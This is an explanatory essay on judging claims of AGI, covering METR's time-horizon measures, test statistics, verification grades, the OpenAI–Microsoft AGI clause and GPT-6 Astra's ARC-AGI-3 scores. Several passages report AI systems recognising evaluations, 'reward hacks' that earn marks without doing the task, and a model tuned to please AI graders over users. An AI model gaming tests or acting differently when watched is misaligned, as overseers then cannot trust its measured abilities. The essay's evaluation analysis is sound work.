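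Selective reporting can make an unreliable system look reliable. If a system succeeds one time in ten and its developer films 20 attempts, the developer has an 88% chance of recording at least one success. Editing can also hide how the system succeeded. 虎嗅网 points out that OpenAI's page of GPT-6 Astra demonstrations disclosed in a footnote that the clips were edited, and that one 15-second clip showed work that had taken 2 minutes and 54 seconds. The disclosure was honest, but viewers couldn't see what was cut or how many earlier takes there were. A developer can remove this doubt by announcing the tasks and the number of attempts in advance, then publishing every result.

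*Unequal human baselines* can bias a comparison for or against an AI system. METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a skilled person needs for it. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. When METR does time people, it averages only the successful attempts. If only the best two of five people finish a task, each in an hour, calling it a one-hour task understates its difficulty. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting failed attempts would raise the estimates of what AI systems can do by 28–47%.

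The people METR times are new to each project, so they probably take longer than somebody who works on it every day, which makes the AI systems look more capable. ErnestScribbler calculates that if the human times were all off in the same direction, by as much as one person usually differs from another, the estimates would change by a factor of 2.3. Evaluators can reduce these errors by timing more people, counting their failures, and describing who they were and what they already knew.

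The *harness* matters because it determines what a model can remember and do between steps. When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to another program, Inspect, its estimate for OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, though that rise could easily be due to chance. These changes are small compared with the 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. A developer who tries ten harnesses on a test and reports the best result has partly selected for luck. METR avoids this by adjusting the harness on a small set of practice tasks before it runs the main test.

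Finally, a model may *recognise a test* and behave differently than it does in ordinary use. Unusually tidy instructions might be enough to give the test away. Gemini 3 Deep Think recognised ARC puzzles well enough to use their colour code when nobody had mentioned colours. OpenAI's own safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), found that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz judges the model very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

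When a system shows signs of recognizing a test, testers still don't know how much that recognition affects its score. To measure the effect, they could take 200 ordinary jobs, present a random half as an exam and the other half as customers' requests, and compare the results. They also need to read records of what the system did. METR searches its test runs for "reward hacks", in which a system gets the marks without doing the task, and several people review the suspicious runs.

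### How many successes are enough

Even a perfectly fair test can give a misleading result if it is too short. Suppose a system repairs each bicycle successfully with probability p, and that one repair doesn't affect the next. The chance that it succeeds n times in a row is pⁿ. To show that p is above 95%, a tester needs a run of successes so long that a system with a 95% success rate would rarely manage it. If "rarely" means at most 5% of the time, the condition is:

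0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

A system with a 95% success rate has a 5.1% chance of completing 58 repairs without a failure and a 4.8% chance of completing 59. So it takes 59 successes out of 59 to show a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, showing 99% takes 299 out of 299, and 99.9% takes 2,995 out of 2,995. A single failure increases the number of trials needed to 93 for a 95% success rate and 473 for 99%.

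The tester has to choose the number of trials in advance. If ten companies each run 59 trials on a system that succeeds exactly 95% of the time, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them sees no failures. If only that company publishes, its result will look much stronger than it is.

Repeating one task 59 times isn't enough either. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A tester who picked a task from the first third could run it 59 times without a failure and learn nothing about the other tasks.

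The trials therefore have to be different jobs, chosen at random from everything the claim covers. For bicycle repair, a tester could draw them from the records of many repair shops. Someone who claims that a system is 95% reliable in each of 20 occupations needs at least 59 jobs from each, or 1,180 in all, because a pooled average could hide an occupation in which the system nearly always fails. No complete list of tasks exists for general intelligence, so the calculation can support only a narrower claim about a specified range of tasks.

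### What happens when 50% isn't good enough

Many published scores require much less reliability than this. METR's best-known measure, the *50% time horizon*, is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which METR predicts an AI system will succeed half the time. It measures how hard a task the system can manage, not how long the system can keep working, and systems usually finish several times faster than people.

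To calculate it, METR runs a system six times on each of its tasks and fits a curve that relates success to the time a person needs. The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t / h)ᵇ]

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which is the value of t at which (t / h)ᵇ is one quarter.

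GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The drop is larger for a more recent model, from 12 hours at 50% to 70 minutes at 80%. 虎嗅网 reports these figures for GPT-6 Astra, but it has probably named the wrong model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives 12 hours as METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describes GPT-6 Astra as able to finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

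Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the time horizon in these figures to about a tenth, whichever model they describe. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon fell by the same factor, it would drop from a 40-hour week to about four hours. Both would be impressive, but someone who leaves a system unsupervised should care more about the four-hour figure, and perhaps about the horizon at an even higher success rate.

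Extending the curve for the 12-hour model to 95% success would give a time horizon of about five minutes. I wouldn't trust that figure, because the curve assumes that tasks get harder for AI systems at a steady rate each time the human time doubles. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

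The estimates for long tasks are also very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model with an estimated 12-hour horizon. The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough for the model. According to tdko, correcting a modelling mistake had already lowered the estimate from 14.5 hours. METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the set with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

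### Four grades of checking

So far, avoiding mistakes has been the tester's job. Readers usually can't see whether the tester avoided them, so they have to consider who checked the result and how.

| Grade | What happens | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The developer tests its own system | Any of the problems above, with nobody placed to notice |
| Outside rerun | Someone else runs the system on known tasks | The developer may have trained it on those tasks |
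| Private test | Someone else runs it on tasks the developer has never seen | The tasks may be too few, or measure the wrong ability |
| Mechanical proof | A program checks every step of the answer | The system may have proved the wrong statement, or had help |

A developer's self-report is some evidence, since developers know their systems best and a false claim can embarrass them. But the claim about ten mathematical problems shows how easily enthusiastic people can claim more than they have checked. An outside rerun, which takes METR one to two weeks per model, at least shows that the score doesn't depend on the developer's own setup. Private tests are better still, and Burnell and colleagues would add an audit of the tasks and results.

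Outside checkers depend on the access a developer allows them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research, but kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. METR's judgement is still stronger evidence than Anthropic's claims alone, but readers have to trust that judgement instead of examining the evidence themselves, and METR acknowledges that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

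Mathematics allows a much stronger check. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a form that leaves no step to the reader's judgement. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if a step is missing. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds.

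In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open mathematical problems, one of them open since 1999. 虎嗅网 reports that this time the company published 249 pages of manuscript and formal proofs that anyone could check by computer. In November Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and that proof is also in Lean. People can accept these theorems without trusting OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes them the best-verified achievements of any AI system.

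A program can't confirm on its own that a formal statement means what it should, so a person still has to check. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out the requirement that the two numbers be prime, the proof checker Lean would accept a trivial proof. Reading a one-page statement and its definitions is still much easier than reading hundreds of pages of proof.

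Lean also can't show where a proof came from. It would accept a valid proof that a model had copied from an old journal, so it wouldn't have caught the mistake of October 2025. It doesn't count failed attempts or record how much people helped. Proving even a very hard theorem is also only one success in one field. Mechanical proof gives near-certainty that a result is correct, but a claim of general ability still needs many results from many kinds of work.

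### Judging research without an answer key

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. When choosing which research to do, for example, the only sure way to find out whether a proposal is worthwhile may be to spend a year on it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge AI safety research proposals about as well as experienced researchers can.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals out of five, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. For each pair, a model had to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

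The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on about 55 of 92 pairs, or 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and since Fable 5 was the best of many models, its score is only weak evidence that it did better than guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, any score from about 40% to 60% is consistent with guessing, so the test can't reliably show which of two models has better judgement.

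The human figure is uncertain too. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised this to 68%, and keeping only the pairs with a wide gap raised it to 77%. The remaining comparisons are fairly easy, and even when the researchers agree, they may be wrong about which projects would succeed. One reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 did little reasoning and had no web search. More effort might have changed both scores.

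The test is still reasonable evidence that models in 2026 judged such proposals less well than researchers did. But it leaves far more room for argument than a proof in Lean, because a critic can question the answer key as well as the answers. A stronger test would be to carry out a random sample of the proposals and check whether the models or the researchers had predicted the results better.

### Do tests favour work that is easy to mark?

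The contrast between Lean and TASTE suggests a reason to discount good scores. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works best when a program can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded, as in mathematics and coding. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that a program can mark. If systems improve fastest on checkable work, and tests consist mostly of checkable work, test scores will make the systems look more general than they are.

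METR found that AI systems did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program marked it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems for the November update, and that METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

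GPT-6.2 Astra is a more anecdotal example. 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) reports that it was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and that it needed 64% fewer actions than the human baseline on the public games. But one early tester, Matt Shumer, called it basically unusable. Another, Theo Browne, thought it was OpenAI's worst release ever, while also praising its reviewing and occasional original solutions. Two people's first impressions don't outweigh a benchmark, but they concern whether a system does what its user meant, which the games don't measure.

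Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap by comparing horizons based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios probably exaggerate the effect of easy marking, because Naam derived the METR-based horizons from a broader index of ability instead of measuring them directly, and because staff may give AI systems some tasks that nobody could do as described. Each ratio amounts to about five doublings. Even if half of those doublings came from such differences, horizons on real work would be about a sixth of what the benchmark suggests.

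Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that models can be worse at something and still be improving at it. Models are getting better at scoring arguments in philosophy and decision theory, and on the current trend they would match experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd also mentions a test of research taste that does have an answer key. A model designs experiments to improve another model, and it scores higher if it reaches the same performance with less computing. Scores rose faster from about the start of 2026, which makes the poor results on TASTE look less like a fixed limit.

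Todd argues that checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on less checkable tasks, only more slowly, and that skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over. METR's comparison of different fields fits this, since it found similar rates of growth but very different levels. Benchmarks are limited evidence, though, because anyone who builds one for law or philosophy has to be able to mark it, and will tend to leave out the parts that are hard to mark. Todd's examples from the market avoid this problem, but they may not show progress on less checkable tasks. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, for instance, but firms may be buying help with routine documents.

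Todd and Naam's most useful disagreement is about how fast horizons on real work are growing. These horizons are about five doublings behind benchmark horizons, a factor of 33. If they also doubled every four months, as METR's benchmark horizons roughly do, they would reach today's benchmark figure in about 20 months, close to Todd's estimate that harder-to-check skills are a couple of years behind. But Naam finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. Four months of data from one company can't settle the question, but another year of the same figures from several companies, with the tasks described, might.

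That growth rate matters for forecasts, but whether a system is already an AGI depends on what it can do now. On that question, the checkable-task argument is sound even if Todd is right about the future. A system that proves famous theorems but can't yet design a useful test of another AI system has a large gap in its abilities today, however quickly that gap may close.

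## Who gets to declare AGI: the OpenAI–Microsoft clause, 2019 to 2026

From July 2019 to April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Disputes about whether a system is an AGI usually have no financial consequences, but this one could have moved billions of dollars. The two companies knew more about OpenAI's systems than any outsider did, and each had a financial reason to prefer a particular answer.

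### The licence for "pre-AGI" technology

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) said it needed a lot of money for computing and intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal would not cover AGI itself. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the aim was to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company.

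OpenAI's announcement described AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. The contract, which became public only in 2026 as a trial exhibit, set a different standard. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This matches the Charter's definition, except that it usefully requires a single system rather than a collection of narrow ones. A machine that did most ordinary jobs slightly better than the people who hold them would meet the contract's definition but might not be a world expert in anything.

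OpenAI's board decided whether a system met the standard. In late 2023 it had six members, three of whom ran the company: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. VentureBeat reported that once the board decided OpenAI had reached AGI, the licence and other commercial terms would not cover that system. An early decision would let OpenAI keep its most valuable product to itself and leave Microsoft, which had paid for much of the research, with older models. Microsoft would have access to new models for longer if the board decided late.

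The best defence of this arrangement is that the board belonged to a nonprofit. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises technology companies, told VentureBeat that OpenAI regarded humanity as the board's beneficiary and wanted most directors to hold no equity. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, saw no legal obstacle to letting a board decide whether AGI had been reached, but thought the structure could lead to a "big dispute" with Microsoft. Courts usually give directors broad discretion, so if Microsoft had sued, a court would probably have asked whether the directors had decided honestly and carefully, rather than the much harder question of whether the system outperformed humans.

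Microsoft also had influence outside the courts. The board fired Altman in November 2023, for reasons it never fully disclosed. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft helped drive the push that brought Altman back and led most of the old board to resign. Bret Taylor, who now chairs OpenAI's foundation, has said that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one, according to California Insider. There is no sign that the AGI clause caused any of this, but a board whose members can lose their seats under pressure from Microsoft is not an independent judge of whether OpenAI has reached AGI.

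### The ability to earn about $100 billion

In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, the companies added a test called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to, even if it had not yet done so. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's share of these profits was $92 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a figure of about $100 billion for all the earliest investors. The board still decided whether the test was met, but Microsoft had to approve the method.

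The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit threshold as an addition to the requirement about economically valuable work. Under a profit threshold alone, Legg's trading algorithm might qualify as AGI.

The larger problem is that the figure measured what investors were owed. According to a January 2023 Microsoft memo that came up at the trial, the $92 billion would grow by 20% a year from 2025, plus inflation. Even without inflation, it would reach about $110 billion in 2025, $132 billion in 2026 and $159 billion in 2027. If the AGI threshold rose on the same schedule, a system capable of earning Microsoft $150 billion would have qualified in 2026 but not in 2027. The reports also mention no time limit for earning the money, so a product that made $2 billion a year would reach $100 billion in 50 years.

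The threshold made more sense as a commercial term. It protected Microsoft from losing its exclusive rights before it could expect its full return. OpenAI would still gain from an early finding that AGI had been reached, but Microsoft could resist one through its power to approve the method.

The disagreement came to a head in 2025, and the companies settled it by bargaining. OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm, but Microsoft could veto the plan and wanted the AGI clause removed. Altman suggested that AGI was within sight. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed claims to have reached an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% annual growth in the world economy as the real test. Both may have been sincere, but neither would have made a good judge, because each man's view of how close AGI was suited his own company.

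### The expert panel of October 2025

The agreement that ended this standoff took away OpenAI's power to decide alone. If OpenAI declared AGI, OpenAI (2025) announced, an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. The new terms also reduced what depended on the answer, and the terms of April 2026 reduced it much further:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
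| Where OpenAI could sell direct access to its models | Only on Microsoft's cloud, until AGI | On any cloud |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

In October 2025, OpenAI still had plenty to gain from an early finding that it had reached AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at roughly 20%. For every $12 billion of annual revenue, OpenAI would have paid Microsoft $2.4 billion a year, or another $200 million for each month that verification was delayed. An early finding would have lost Microsoft the same amount, but Microsoft would have recovered some of it through its stake of about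 27% in OpenAI. A declaration of AGI would also have freed Microsoft from a limit on the computing power it could use to build its own AGI with OpenAI's technology.

The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI. It could therefore stop a premature claim, which Fortune (2025) reports was Microsoft's worry, but it could do nothing if OpenAI built an AGI and delayed or withheld the declaration.

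The companies explained in some detail what would follow from the panel's verdict, but said almost nothing about how the panel would reach it. Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, noted that they did not disclose who would sit on the panel or how they would choose its members. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* found no published criteria either. The announcement also left open who would pay the members, what access they would have to OpenAI's systems, and what would happen if they disagreed or either company rejected their verdict.

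Even the definition was uncertain. Fortune described OpenAI's public definition as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. That definition would be easier to meet than the one in the 2019 contract, which requires a system to outperform people and doesn't exclude physical work. A panel could have reached opposite verdicts on the same system depending on which definition it used.

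The standard of proof would have mattered too. Suppose the panel picked 100 jobs at random from the whole economy, weighted by working hours, and found that a system outperformed people in 55 of them. If the panel started with no opinion about the true share, it should be about 84% confident that the share is above half. That would meet the usual standard in civil cases, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. A panel that wanted 95% confidence would have to reject the claim, because it would need at least 59 jobs. Hundreds of millions of dollars could therefore depend on a difference of four jobs and on a rule that nobody outside the two companies had seen.

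In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement that their own terms had not changed. They wrote that the "contractual definition of AGI" "remains the same", as does the process for determining it (OpenAI, 2026). The statement confirmed that a definition existed but did not quote it.

### Replacing the definition with a date

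Two months later the companies dropped the process, at least for payments. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* notes that the companies did not specify the cap. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. That is probably right, although the announcement did not mention the rights to research methods, which had also depended on the panel.

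Payments under these terms depend on dates and revenue, so nobody has to decide whether AGI has arrived. Accountants can settle a dispute about the amounts, but they could not settle one about AGI. Because an early or late finding of AGI no longer changes the payments, the companies have one less reason to exaggerate or play down what their systems can do. When Brockman suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, this did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

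Microsoft argues that greater predictability helps both companies build and run AI systems at scale. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) likewise reports that they wanted clearer financial terms. Those who think dates make better triggers than any definition can add that the companies had tried using definitions for years without success. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that Altman and Nadella still had no shared definition when they appeared together on a podcast after the October agreement.

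This argument seems correct for dividing up revenue. But the 2019 terms were also meant to keep Microsoft from having a licence to an AGI, and a fixed date can't do that. If OpenAI builds an AGI in 2027, Microsoft will have a licence to it for about five years. If AGI arrives in 2035, the licence will already have expired, for reasons unrelated to the technology. A fixed date wouldn't work for a contract or law that imposes safety duties on whoever builds an AGI either, because the duties should begin when the system exists.

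The October 2025 terms already contained two compromises. A long-stop date limited how much a dispute about AGI could cost, and the terms also set a limit on computing power, which engineers can measure without agreeing on what intelligence is. But computing power is a poor measure of ability, since a better method can produce a more capable system with less of it.

### Musk's request to a court

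In early 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court and asked for a ruling that GPT-4 was an AGI and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. Musk had helped to found OpenAI, left in 2018, and started a competing AI company in 2023. If the court had agreed with him, it would have decided a question that the contract left to OpenAI's board.

The request was weak on the evidence, because GPT-4 needed constant direction and did not outperform people at most economically valuable work. The court would also have had to choose a definition of AGI, and OpenAI had supplied several. In later counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) described AGI simply as AI "with the ability to outperform humans". Taken literally, that definition would include a chess program.

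No court ruled on the question. Musk dropped the case in June 2024 and brought a new one in federal court that August. A judge refused to dismiss it in January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported. The trial began in late April, the same day OpenAI and Microsoft announced their new terms. By then the dispute was about whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity. Musk wanted up to $134 billion in damages, Altman and Brockman removed, and OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business reversed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

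Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case", The Information reported, and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. A verdict for either side would therefore not have changed GPT-4's status. This was sensible case management, but it also suggests that anyone who wants a court to enforce an AGI clause should write the test into the contract. A judge can then decide whether the parties followed the agreed procedure without having to define intelligence.

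### Who else could check

METR and similar evaluators have the technical skill to run such a test. METR relies on donations and does not charge developers for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it needs developers to give it access, and when it assessed Anthropic's claims about faster research, Anthropic decided which of the evidence readers could see. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to publish a harsh verdict, even if the company doesn't pay it. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, have public money and more authority, but their governments may want their own AI industries to succeed.

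Miles Brundage, who has a bet with Gary Marcus about AI's abilities, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on this problem directly. AVERI launched in January 2026, having raised about $7.5 million, and wants rigorous outside audits of the leading developers to become normal. It argues that auditors need secure access to information that companies don't publish, and proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited examination of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

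These proposals concern safety and security claims, and AVERI does not certify AGI. But someone examining an AGI claim would need much the same access to see failed attempts, check the training data for test questions, and confirm that a single system produced all the results. Brundage used to work at OpenAI and will lose his bet if AI falls short. Neither fact disqualifies him from designing audits, but he should probably not sit on a panel that judges whether OpenAI has built an AGI.

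A contract can solve some problems that independent evaluators can't solve alone. Two companies that both want a credible answer can require each other to open their records, and can pay equal amounts into a fund for the examiners before anyone knows the findings. As in ordinary arbitration, each company could name one examiner and those two could choose a third. OpenAI and Microsoft may have planned something like this for their panel, but they never published enough for anyone to tell.

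## GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: one claim held against each definition

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate browsers, spreadsheets and other desktop software much as a person does. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On whether Astra marked the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model."

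He was less definite when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, calling it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". That is closer to a prediction about how people will use the word "AGI" than to a claim about what one system can do.

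Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on Sunday 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia made the more than 100,000 chips that trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Nvidia's financial interest is a good reason to want evidence from somebody else, though it doesn't make Huang wrong.

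Neither man named a definition or a test. The Next Web attributes a definition to Brockman, "systems generally smarter than humans", but the remarks it quotes don't include those words. That definition wouldn't have settled much. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) which humans the phrase refers to, what the systems must be smarter at, and with what tools. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

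### The claim against four definitions

We can still assess the claim against definitions that others have proposed. In this table, "not met" means the published evidence counts against Astra, and "not tested" means no published result comes close to settling the question.

| Definition | What it requires | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Checked action | Does new mental tasks as reliably as competent people | Not met |
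| Checked action | Does new physical tasks as reliably as competent people | Not tested |
| Checked action | Someone independent has checked the whole range | Not met |
| Human cognitive abilities | Matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities | Not tested |
| Efficient learning | Matches the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Not met |
| Efficient learning | Matches the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved | Met |
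| Efficient learning | Learns any skill a person can, as efficiently | Not tested |
| Economic | Outperforms people at most desk work | Not tested |
| Economic | Outperforms people at most work of all kinds | Not tested |

This evidence doesn't show that Astra is an AGI under any of the four definitions. But most of the entries are "not tested", so for three of the definitions it doesn't show that Astra isn't one either.

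### Two scores on the same games

Astra's best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the rules and aims of small unfamiliar games and scores higher the fewer actions it takes. The ARC Prize Foundation ran Astra on its semi-private games with two different harnesses. ARC Prize published the scores and costs at several levels of reasoning effort (costs here are to the nearest $1,000):

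| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,000 | 98.6%, $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,000 | 98.4%, $18,000 |
| High | 54.8%, $41,000 | 99.9%, $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,000 | 98.4%, $19,000 |

With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The other harness, a "provider adapter", preserved Astra's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read. It also condensed the conversation when it got long.

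More reasoning usually made the runs cheaper because Astra needed fewer actions to finish a game. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) reports that Astra with the adapter scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none.

There is a good case that 99.9% is the score that describes the system. The people who set the human baseline remembered their thoughts between moves, so the standard harness gives the model a handicap they didn't have. People will also generally use Astra with its memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the adapter changes two settings to better match real use, and that neither change specifically targets ARC-AGI-3. If we judge whole systems, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, the adapter is part of what we are judging.

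The argument for using the 62.7% score is that every model gets the same simple interface, so differences between scores are more likely to come from the models. A harness can raise a score a great deal. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026), Nvidia had recently reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 by giving Claude Opus 5 sophisticated memory and tools, though the model scored only about 30% without them. People outside OpenAI also can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so they can't check exactly what it contributes.

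Constantin's title goes too far, because preserving a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning was good. But Nvidia's engineers may have built some of the problem-solving into their more elaborate tools. On balance, 99.9% better describes the system Brockman and Huang were talking about, and 62.7% is better for comparing it with other models.

People often mixed the two up. OpenAI compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous best model, but Constantin notes that Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score.

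### How Astra compared with people

ARC Prize found that on 96% of levels, Astra took fewer actions than the median person tested. That figure almost certainly comes from the runs with the adapter, because a system that did this well on 96% of levels could hardly lose 37 points on the other 4%.

The baseline also leaves out people who got stuck, which makes it higher than an average across all testers. TechRepublic reports that the average human tester scored 48%. If that is right, Astra outscored the average tester even with the standard harness, and "not met" in the table means only that it scored below the people who finished.

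Astra solved the games by working out their rules and writing them down as logical statements in a shorthand it invented. It used these statements to keep track of the game and plan its next actions. Marcus reproduces an example from ARC Prize that begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)". It records the level, the direction a central hub was pointing, and then the lengths of the moving parts.

This is some evidence of understanding in Bieger and Thórisson's sense, meaning an accurate model of how a thing's parts affect one another. A system that had only memorised successful moves would have no use for such notes. But the games are unusually suited to this method, because they have a small grid, exact rules and nothing that moves between turns. A plumber's notes on an old house could never be so complete, so we can't assume the skill carries over.

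The foundation called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", Information Age reports. That fits the foundation's definition, which requires a system to learn *any* skill a person can. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told the magazine that the games measure only fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation. He was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Shane Legg's proposed search for failures would be a good way to test that.

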